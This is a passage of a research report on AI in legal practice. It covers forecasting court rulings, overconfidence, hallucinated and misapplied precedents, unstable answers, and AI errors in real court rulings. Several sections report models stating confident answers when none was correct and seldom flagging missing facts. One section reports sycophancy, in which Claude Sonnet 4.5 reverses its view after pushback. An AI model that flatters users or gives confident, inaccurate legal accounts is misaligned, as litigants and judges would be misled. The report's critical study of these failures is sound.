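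Discarding recent claims may not be enough either. A model that has memorised a win for the petitioner could justify it with claims based only on old, favourable precedents, and these would all pass the date check. Ovcharov looked for memorisation by comparing accuracy on decisions up to 2023 with accuracy on those from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the newer decisions. But two models whose training data ended before 2025 had a similar drop to the others, which suggests that the newer decisions were harder to predict, rather than that the models had memorised the older ones.

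### The effect of the judge

Most predictors treat judges as interchangeable, which leaves out useful information. Copus and Hübert's estimate for the Ninth Circuit suggests that many cases could go either way depending on who hears them. In 2020, Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames.

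Zambrano studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but does not specify how to weigh them. Children went to live with their mother in 67.3% of the rulings and with their father in 22.3%, and the rest had shared arrangements. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what each parent requested and whether there was a history of abuse. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a general model on the rulings of all the other judges.

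The best model of a single judge had a macro-F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model. But with the method that produced the 92.85%, three of the 13 judges' models scored below the general one, so the results are more mixed than the article's conclusion that models of individual judges "consistently" do better.

The top score also comes from only 63 test rulings, of which the model got 60 right. In a second run with different training settings, it got 57 right and its macro-F1 fell to 86.54%. The two headline figures come from different sets of cases, so some judges may have had easier ones. But Zambrano also tested the models on other judges' cases and found that one judge's patterns did not carry over to another.

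Leakage is a risk here too. The extracted facts include whether each parent is fit to raise the child and is involved in the child's life. Parents dispute these points before a hearing, and the judgment records the judge's conclusions about them. If the model's input includes the judge's finding that the father is unfit, it already reveals most of the outcome.

Since March 2019, it has been a crime in France to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The penalty can be five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Zambrano complied by replacing each name with a random French word before linking the judge to any outcome.

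That solution works for research, but a parent who wants to know what a particular judge is likely to do needs the judge's name. The ban protects judges from pressure and makes it harder for lawyers to steer cases towards sympathetic judges, but it also makes it harder for the public to discover that similar families get different treatment. Zambrano describes a study by Claire Barale and colleagues that found such differences in asylum cases. Vulnerable groups, including minors, did much better before judges with high approval rates, but the courts disproportionately assigned them to judges with low rates.

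### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The strongest tests use cases that the court decided after the model's training ended. Stiglitz took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, and trained it further on about a thousand Supreme Court decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. He gave the model the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, including how often each justice questioned or interrupted each side, but no commentary by journalists or other forecasters.

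The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A simulation then turns these probabilities into a forecast for the case. Suppose a smaller court has three judges, each with a 70% chance of voting to reverse. If they vote independently, the probability that all three vote to reverse is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. Two votes are enough to reverse, so the chance of a reversal is the sum, 78.4%. It would be closer to 70% if the judges tended to vote together.

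The model correctly forecast 82% of the cases and 74% of the individual votes. The human comparison comes from FantasySCOTUS, a contest in which people predict the justices' votes. The crowd correctly predicted 76.36% of the 55 cases in the October 2024 term and 83.05% of cases in the term before, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Stiglitz reports that the crowd predicted roughly 80% of the votes correctly.

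The model could be worse at predicting votes but better at predicting cases because the number of correct votes doesn't determine whether the predicted winner is right. A forecaster who gets eight of nine votes right can still name the wrong winner if the case is decided by one vote, and one who predicts a 5–4 reversal when the court reverses unanimously will name the right winner but get four votes wrong.

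The model outscored the crowd by about three cases out of 55. With so few cases, chance alone could move its score by ten points in either direction, so we can't conclude that it is better than people. Stiglitz also urges caution about the small sample. The input may also have contained hints of the outcomes, because he used leading language models to extract information from the briefs, and some of them may have already learned how the cases ended.

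Stiglitz reports that the model is well calibrated, so a lawyer can act on a 90% forecast and disregard a 55% one. The model was right about 90% of the cases decided in June, when the court usually issues its most controversial rulings. This may be because the justices divide along familiar ideological lines in those cases. Criminal procedure cases were much harder to predict. Information from the oral argument improved the forecasts a lot for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

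General-purpose models can predict rulings without special training. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before that term, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The four models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from relying on the court's usual ideological divisions, with little analysis of the case itself. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically sensitive cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds.

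That term was also fairly easy to forecast. The law professor Aaron Nielson writes in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* (2026) that the court decided almost every case as most observers expected, especially after oral argument. A high score for a model in such a year is weaker evidence of skill than the same score in a year of surprises.

Some forecasters have published predictions before the court ruled. For The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), lawyers gave three commercial tools, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same materials from *Chatrie v. United States*, a pending case about police access to phone location data. One case cannot show how accurate the tools are. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) had a better design, inviting the public to compete with The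 Economist's language models on several pending cases, so neither side could know the answers.

### How sure the newest models are

Nobody seems to have published calibration figures for the newest language models on undecided court cases. Related tests suggest that a chatbot's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to choose the correct legal holding, the rule a case stands for, from a list that sometimes contained no correct answer. When no listed holding was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Over the whole test, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 points for two models built to make decisions.

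That test measures knowledge of the law, not forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested forecasting with 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, but they covered general events. All the models were overconfident. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than giving every event the same 40% probability, and only slightly. GPT-5.2 had the worst calibration despite much longer reasoning. These are 2025 models, and later ones may have improved.

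Developers can correct a tool's overconfidence if they have enough past forecasts to compare with results. If its 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, developers can have it display 70% instead. This is practical for employment claims, where there are thousands of similar cases, but the Supreme Court's fifty-odd cases a year are too few for a reliable correction.

### Facts that a client leaves out

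Most of these tests assume that somebody has already worked out which facts matter, but ordinary people often don't know. In a small experiment for *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), students read about a civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students mentioned 86.6% of the key details, and the other students mentioned 68.1%.

The team then built a test from 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each judgment, they wrote two consultations, one with all the key facts and one with some missing. They then asked models whether the court had supported each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. A model scores 1 for perfect agreement with the court and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Confusing full support with dismissal lowers the score most.

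| Model | All key facts | Some facts missing | Facts missing, but the model may ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.623 | 0.428 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.592 | 0.357 | 0.428 |

Claude Opus 5 lost a third of its score when facts were missing, and asking up to three rounds of questions recovered less than half of the loss. In a preliminary test, three models told the user that important information was missing in at most 7.3% of their answers, and often just predicted a verdict. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit and forgets to mention a signed inventory may therefore get a confident prediction based on different facts from those the judge will hear.

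Even the scores in the first column probably overstate how well the models would do in real use. The researchers chose the key facts from those the court relied on in its reasoning, and this selection reveals which of the many facts in a dispute turned out to matter. They also simulated users who answered the models' questions cooperatively and truthfully.

### Settling a case and deciding one

The best argument for forecasts is that they help people avoid a trial. Suppose a sacked worker claims €20,000, and a trial would cost each side €3,000. The worker puts the chance of winning at 70%, so a trial seems worth €14,000 − €3,000, or €11,000. The employer puts it at 20%, and so expects to lose €4,000 + €3,000, or €7,000. They will not settle, because the worker wants at least €11,000 and the employer will pay no more than €7,000. If both accept a forecast of 35%, any settlement between €4,000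 and €10,000 leaves both better off than a trial.

The forecast only has to be better calibrated than the parties' own guesses for this. But settlements also change the data that future models can learn from. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when one side is clearly stronger, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly the uncertain ones. Stiglitz found some support for this in the model's forecasts, most of which put the chance of reversal a little above 50%. A model trained only on judgments may therefore mislead someone with an unusually strong or weak claim, because its training data contains few such claims.

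Stiglitz also worries about the claims that people give up. A case that would probably lose under current law may persuade a court to change that law. If every such claimant sees a forecast of a 10% chance of winning and accepts a small settlement, the court never gets the opportunity to do so.

The danger is greater if judges follow the forecasts. Suppose a tribunal has for years wrongly rejected claims by agency workers. A model trained on its decisions will give the next agency worker a low chance of winning, which accurately reflects how the tribunal usually rules. If a judge treats the forecast as guidance and rejects the claim, that decision becomes training data for the next version. The model's measured accuracy then rises because judges are following it, while the legal error becomes harder to notice. Risk scores for criminal defendants can have a similar effect.

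Supporters reply that courts should treat like cases alike, and that a judge who departs from the usual result ought to know it. This is a reasonable argument for showing judges how similar cases ended, particularly if they see the forecast only after reaching a provisional view. But a forecast does not show whether the usual result is correct, which is the question the agency worker's advocate needs the judge to consider.

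Courts can also use prediction to study their own judgments without applying it to a pending case. In 2021, Wang Yuzhong and colleagues trained separate models on criminal judgments from different Chinese regions and gave them all the same test cases. The predicted sentences differed significantly between regions. A court can investigate whether local conditions justify such a difference. If they don't, an appeal court or the legislature can correct it openly.

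Stiglitz points out that courts also control much of the information that forecasters need. They can decide when to announce which judges will hear a case, and whether to name the author of an opinion. Announcing the panel late makes it harder for the parties to base a settlement on the judges' records, but it also makes the parties' forecasts less accurate.

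## Do AI tools state precedent correctly and answer consistently?

Language models invent cases less often than they did in 2023, but they still cite real cases for points those cases do not support, even when given the full judgment. Their answers to hard legal questions can also change when someone repeats or rewords the question, or when one side has a better advocate. Most of the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current tools may do better.

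### Four ways to get a precedent wrong

Suppose a tool tells a judge that in *Reed v. Marsh*, an imaginary appeal case, the court stopped a landlord from keeping a deposit because the tenant had repainted a wall. The statement could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Example | How to find it | How much retrieval helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Reed v. Marsh* does not exist | Look up the name and reference | A lot |
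| Misquotation | The case exists, but the quoted sentence is not in it | Search the judgment for the words | A lot, if the model copies the text |
| Unsupported point | The case was about unpaid rent, and only the losing side mentioned the paint | Read the judgment | Somewhat |
| Overruled case | A higher court rejected the rule five years later | Search later judgments | Only if the search also finds the later case |

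Retrieval gives the model real cases from a database, so it can copy a case's name and reference instead of composing them from memory. But the model still has to distinguish what the court decided from what the losing side argued or a dissenting judge wrote. A search also usually returns the closest documents it can find, even if none answers the question.

Retrieval doesn't eliminate invented sources either. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a study of 221,000 web addresses that models gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% were fabricated, even when the models had retrieval.

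### The first measurements

The founding study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, tested general-purpose models on American federal cases. The questions included which precedent a decision cited, whether two cases agreed, and in what year a case was overruled. Some questions asked for the year in which a case was overruled even though no court had overruled it, to test whether the models would accept the false premise. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

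Some of the prompts called for only a year or a reference, which left little room for an answer like "I don't know" and probably raised the rates. The models are also now several generations old.

Varun Magesh, Dahl and colleagues published the best-known test of commercial legal research tools in 2025. They preregistered the test, committing to a method before collecting results. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), the tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and their hallucination rates were 17% to 33%. Vendors had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations. Taranukhin and Shwartz report that the errors included incorrect answers and answers that the cited source did not support.

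We can't conclude that retrieval cut the error rate from at least 58% to at most 33%, because the two studies used different questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal AI research in general, which has measured tasks too different for the results to be combined into one error rate.

The commercial tools have also changed since then. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes newer Westlaw and Lexis+ features advertised as quickly surveying the laws of all 50 states, though few technical details are available about the Lexis+ one. But an American public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, for example, a tool might describe a split between the courts and cite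 a real case that doesn't mention a split. One lawyer's experience can't give us an error rate, but it fits the pattern that Magesh and colleagues found.

### Invented cases since GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues made the longest series of measurements. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

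The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues do not establish what caused it.

Even a low rate matters in a document with many citations. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case (1 − 0.9877²⁰). At 6.57%, the chance is 74%. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a reader has more to check. The test did not count real cases cited for the wrong point.

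Models seem to cite statutes more accurately than precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned in exam answers by models including OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Of the mentions of precedents, 66.9% were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% for statutes. A likely reason is that textbooks and websites repeat a well-known statute many times, while an ordinary judgment may appear only once in the training data. Every model hallucinated less often when the prompt included legal provisions as well as example answers.

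### Misreading a judgment

*When Citations Mislead?* tests what happens when retrieval has already found the right case. Seven models received the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line description of it, like the ones lawyers put in brackets after a citation. They had to judge whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it, or did not contain enough information to do either. A language model wrote the 3,396 descriptions.

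On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted almost half of the unaddressed descriptions, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted under 4%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it also seems to have written the descriptions.

Contradictions are probably easier to detect because a model only has to find the sentence that contradicts a description, whereas it has to check the whole judgment to establish that support is missing. Models also fill gaps with information from their training. One decision mentioned a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of a traffic law without explaining what that section covers. Most models still accepted the statement that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section does cover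 that offense, so many lawyers would forgive the mistake, but the same tendency could lead a model to attribute a rule from a different case to a judgment.

The models also misjudged about 14% of the descriptions that attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. A lawyer who relied on such a description could cite a dissent as the law.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four models and tested the resulting systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. The questions covered legislation, so the results are limited evidence about precedent, but they show how much the search method affects errors. With keyword search, 20% of GPT-5's answers about the regulation and 8% of those about the code contained at least one unsupported or contradicted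 claim. With the other search method, the rates were 36% and 22%. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, made such errors in nearly half of their answers.

With keyword search, GPT-5's answers about the regulation contained about 18 claims each, and on average 1.5% of the claims in an answer were faulty. A claim checked at random will therefore usually be correct, although one answer in five contains an error.

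The 8% may be too low. Das and colleagues did a second count that included only the answers that contradicted the law. This figure should be lower, but for the civil code it was 17%. The two counts may have compared the answers with different texts.

AI can also check citations written by people or other models, but it has the same weakness. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Many page numbers are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which GPT-5 could not search.

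When Claude Code with Opus 4.8 flagged an error, it was right about 76% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5. But it found only 63% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 84%. Checkers can also flag real cases as invented. Among genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

### Cases that a later court has overruled

In *Hohn v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court overruled its 1945 decision in *House v. Mayo*. The text of the 1945 decision does not mention this, so a tool that summarises it accurately will describe a rule that no longer applies.

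To avoid the mistake, the tool has to find the later case and recognise that it overruled the earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests only the second step, by giving a model the text of a decision such as *Hohn* and asking which case the decision overruled. This is easier than real research, where nobody tells the model that an overruling has taken place.

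Lawyers normally check whether a precedent still stands with a citator, a commercial service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that citators use signals such as coloured flags to warn that a precedent may have lost its force. CourtListener has no such information, so a tool that relies on it alone may present an overruled case as current law. There seems to be no recent public figure for how often the commercial tools make this mistake.

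### When the right authority is missing

A good tool should report when no case supports the point a lawyer wants to make. *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026, tested whether models abstain when no answer offered is correct. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from an American judgment that cites a case, but hides the words stating what that case decided. The model has to choose the missing words from five options. In 1,670 of the questions, the author, M. Mikail Demir, replaced the right option with a similarly worded holding from another case, which made a sixth option, "none of these", correct.

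| Model | Chose a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | 65% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

Jev is a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong choices, but it rejected the right answer about a quarter of the time.

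Demir suggests that the other models guess because of how developers train and grade them. If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. In legal research, however, a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary "I don't know" means some extra searching for the lawyer.

Using two models together reduced wrong citations. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second, much cheaper decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

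If one wrong citation does as much harm as *k* unnecessary checks, the harm, measured in unnecessary checks, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The pair does less harm when *k* is above about 1.1, so a court should prefer it if it considers a wrong citation even slightly worse than an unnecessary check.

The test covered only small, inexpensive language models at low reasoning settings, so the best models of 2026 may decline to answer more often. A real research tool could also run another search first.

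### Asking the same question twice

A tool can state every precedent correctly and still give different answers to the same legal question. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and a request to say who should win. They set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time and should make its answers repeatable. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other when given an identical question.

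Newer models also sometimes change their answers when given the same case again. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) repeatedly gave models the facts of 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer to a case 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. Magistral, a small model, had the lowest figure, at 71%.

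These percentages make the answers look slightly more stable than they are. If a model gives its usual answer 93% of the time, two runs can disagree up to 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07), because either run could give the unusual answer. Two opposing litigants who ask the same question separately may therefore each get an answer that favours them.

### Rewording the question

Judge Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", argued that such models can show how ordinary people use words because they are trained on an enormous variety of writing. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, October 2025) tested this claim on 15 models, using 138 short insurance disputes that depend on the meaning of a word, such as whether a navigation device counts as a car "accessory". Each model received every dispute in nine wordings. These included a question about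 whether the customer was covered, with the answer options given as "yes or no" or "no or yes", and statements for the model to agree or disagree with.

Models reached the same conclusion in all nine wordings of a dispute in only nine of 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did so for five of the 138 disputes, and it was consistent in at least eight wordings for about half. Lawyers could exploit this inconsistency by "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want.

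Requiring consistent answers to all nine wordings is a harsh standard. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of cases.

The study also compared the models' answers with those of native English speakers, using about 30 responses to each dispute that earlier researchers had collected. With its cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" tuned to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and damaged a house insured against a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people answered "covered".

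Fourteen of the 15 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the researchers recorded only the first word of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. The results are a good argument against what some judges were doing in 2024 and 2025, but weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Changing a name should affect the answer even less than changing the wording. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four small or mid-sized models how a Czech court should divide a child's time between divorcing parents, and ran each version of the case 20 times. GPT-5 nano gave the father, Adam, an average of 2% of the time when he had repeatedly hurt the mother, but gave the mother, Eve, 22% when she had hurt the father.

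The answers about Eve varied widely from run to run, so this apparent bias may not be real. When the researchers replaced the names with "Parent1" and "Parent2", the parent in Eve's position got less time than the one in Adam's (5% compared with 15%). The study also covered eight other kinds of behaviour, so a few large differences could arise by chance. The researchers call their results preliminary.

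### Better advocates

A judge should be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend on which side could afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the decisions of models acting as judges depend on the advocate. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case. Then 20 judge set-ups, which differed in the model or how much reasoning it did, decided who should win.

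Each advocate model argued for either side at random. If only the merits mattered, every advocate would therefore win about half the time. The measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of cases each advocate won and *n* is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one wins 75 of 100 cases, the result is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25, which is how far its win rate is above 50%.

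All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. The table shows five of them, with two further tests. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they gave the judge model a single argument against the result it had reached from the facts alone.

| Judge model | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Result changed after one opposing argument |
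|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A court that chose its tool by the first column alone would choose GPT-5 nano, the worst judge in the table. The model seems the hardest to sway in that column because it often failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones. More than half of its decisions also changed with the order.

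Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affects the answers more than ordinary variation between runs does. This is clearly true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed the winner in 18% of cases when the order changed, whereas two identical runs without arguments would disagree in at most 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the winner in 11% of cases, but two identical runs without arguments would disagree in up to 15%, so ordinary variation could explain the whole effect.

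In eight match-ups, an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The one with the summary won more often in all eight. The differences were small, but they suggest that legal substance, not just style, helped persuade the judge models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its answer more often in a conversation. It did so in 11% of trials when it saw only the facts and one opposing argument, but in 55% when the exchange also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. If a judge objects to a tool's first answer, the tool may therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with the law.

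### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment is a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions vary whether the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the description of the defendant did not. Human judges were slightly influenced by whether the defendant was sympathetic. Posner calls the AI a "formalist", meaning it applied the legal rule and ignored everything else.

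This supports using AI where the law gives a judge no discretion, because how likeable a defendant is should not affect whether a court had jurisdiction. It counts against using AI where the law calls for mercy or fairness, as in much of sentencing. The sample of human judges is also small, with 31 judges spread over four versions, or about eight per version.

A model that resists sympathy can still be swayed by other irrelevant influences, as the tests of wording and argument order show. When a model follows precedent strictly, it also matters more that the precedent is correct. The researchers supplied the case law in the experiment, but a model that has to find its own would follow a misread or overruled case just as strictly.

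### The Polish appeal board examination

In November 2025, Karp and colleagues reported the results of testing three AI models on the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model, answered 50 multiple-choice questions and then had to write a judgment on a set of facts. A retrieval system gave them access to Polish legislation, past judgments and an official commentary.

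The models got satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. Their weaknesses included hallucinations, citations of the wrong provisions and poor logical argument. Language models also graded the written answers, and their grades often differed from the official committee's. A court that uses one model to check another's draft should therefore compare some of the results with a human lawyer's assessment.

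All three models are now well behind the best, and a current model might pass. Success on multiple-choice questions did not predict success at writing a judgment, and this finding is more useful because many tests of legal AI are multiple-choice.

### Stable answers and human judges

A tool can be consistent and still be useless. Three of the models in the insurance study each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Two always answered "covered" and one always answered "not covered".

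Developers can make answers more stable by running a model several times and taking the majority answer, but this makes them more accurate only if the model is usually right. Suppose the law favours a landlord, but a model's answer favours the tenant in 70% of runs. The majority of 11 independent runs will favour the tenant about 92% of the time, so the tool will look more reliable but be wrong more often.

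Perfect consistency is also an unfair standard, because human judges do not meet it, as Copus and Hübert's estimate for the Ninth Circuit suggests. Suttle and Lillis chose cases that had divided the judges who heard them. Even if GPT-5.1 changes its answer in 17% of such cases when the arguments swap places, it may be at least as consistent as the courts. We don't know, because there seem to be no figures for how often human judges would change their minds about these cases under the same conditions.

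A fair test would give several judges and models the same case files, vary the order and quality of the arguments in the same way for both groups, and count how often each group's decisions changed. It would also need cases with a clear right answer, to measure correctness separately.

Even if AI tools were only as inconsistent as judges, the consequences would differ. A litigant usually can't ask for another judge because the first was unsympathetic, but anyone can run a chatbot ten times and keep the most favorable answer. Judges also make different mistakes, so an appeal court sees competing views and can choose between them. If every court in a country used the same model, they could all misread a precedent in the same way, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

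## Which AI errors have reached court rulings?

Invented cases, false quotations and evidence from people who had nothing to do with the case have appeared in court rulings. Some of these errors came from a judge's own staff, and others from a lawyer's draft that the judge adopted. The known examples are few compared with the errors in documents that lawyers and litigants file, but nobody knows how many faulty rulings have gone unnoticed.

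### Errors in filings

The main public list of AI errors in court filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, June 2026) reported that the database had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. By October 10, it had 2,184 cases, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The database had grown by about five cases a day since mid-May.

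Members of the public send in many of the cases. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes an exception for some rulings in which people suspected the judge of using AI but nobody confirmed it.

A fake citation in a filing therefore enters the database only if somebody noticed it, the court wrote about it, and Charlotin learned of the decision. In July 2025, when the database had 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were many more (MPR News, 2025).

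The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI, or how many of those contain errors that courts missed. The number of hallucinations recorded in Charlotin's data rose eightfold in a year, but part of that rise could be due to judges and opponents checking more carefully.

In an American case from May 2026, a judge caught errors in a motion before they reached a ruling. A law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's draft of the motion. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion.

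### An intern's research in New Jersey

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) wrote that the intern did this without permission and broke the rules of both his chambers and the law school.

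His staff normally put every draft opinion through several reviews, including a citation check. This time, an early draft went onto the public docket without any of these reviews.

Three weeks later, on July 22, CorMedix's lawyer sent Neals a letter about the errors. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes three kinds:

- The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".
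- It quoted earlier decisions that did not contain the quoted words.
- It described courts as refusing to dismiss lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed.

The misstated outcomes were especially serious because Neals was himself deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit. They made the shareholders' position look stronger than it was.

The lawyer did not ask for a different decision, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and had it removed from public view. On August 19 he issued a new opinion, again refusing to dismiss the lawsuit.

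Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quotes a footnote that does. Neals had told staff orally not to use generative AI for research or drafting. He has now put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of drafts.

### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. As in New Jersey, an early draft went onto the docket without the usual citation check and review.

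Grassley (2025), the senator's letter to Wingate, lists the errors. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not part of the lawsuit, misquoted the state law, and referred to declarations (written witness statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the case. It also claimed the law had already ended certain programmes that apparently never existed.

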